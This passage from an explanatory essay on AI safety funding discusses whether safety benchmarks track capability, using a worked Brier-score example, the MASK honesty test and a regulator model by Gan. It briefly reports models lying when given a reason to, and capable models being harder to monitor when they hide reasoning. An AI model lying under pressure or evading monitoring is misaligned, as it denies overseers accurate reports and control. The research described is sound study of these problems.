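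The choice of measure can create this effect. Suppose one model answers every question with 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time, while another has 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. Both judge their own reliability perfectly, so both have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score instead averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

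first model: 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09

second model: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

A lower Brier score is better, so a model can look safer only because it knows more. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores tracked capability very closely, while calibration error tracked it only weakly.

Other safety measures didn't improve with capability, and some got worse. For example, more capable models had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. In 2025, several of the same researchers followed up with MASK, a test that separates honesty from accuracy. It uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. More capable models can also be harder to monitor if they solve problems without writing out their reasoning.

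These findings weaken the case against funding safety research in general. They show that some safety problems won't be solved just by making models more capable, so a funder can concentrate on those. A correlation across models also doesn't show that safety research caused any gain in capability. The correlation may exist only because more capable models score higher on most tests.

Supporters can also argue that some overlap is useful, because a company will adopt a safety method much sooner if it also improves the product, and may never adopt one that makes the product worse. The harm from overlap also depends on what companies would have done without the grant. If they would have found the same capability gain a few months later, the grant did little harm, but it may also have paid for work they would have done themselves.

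Gan's model suggests that planning depends heavily on whether safety research also advances capabilities. The model compares 13 assumptions about how safety research works, and a regulator must set fixed shares of computing before knowing which one is true. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't advance capabilities, fixed shares add at most 0.15 percentage points of risk compared with a fully informed choice under the same limit on customers' losses. When safety research does advance capabilities, they can add as much as 5.9 points.

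In Gan's model, if safety research also speeds up progress, it causes less delay and customers lose less, so an informed regulator would have required more of it. But the model has only one company. In a real race, rivals might copy the capability gain without the safety method, which would make the overlap more dangerous than Gan's result implies.
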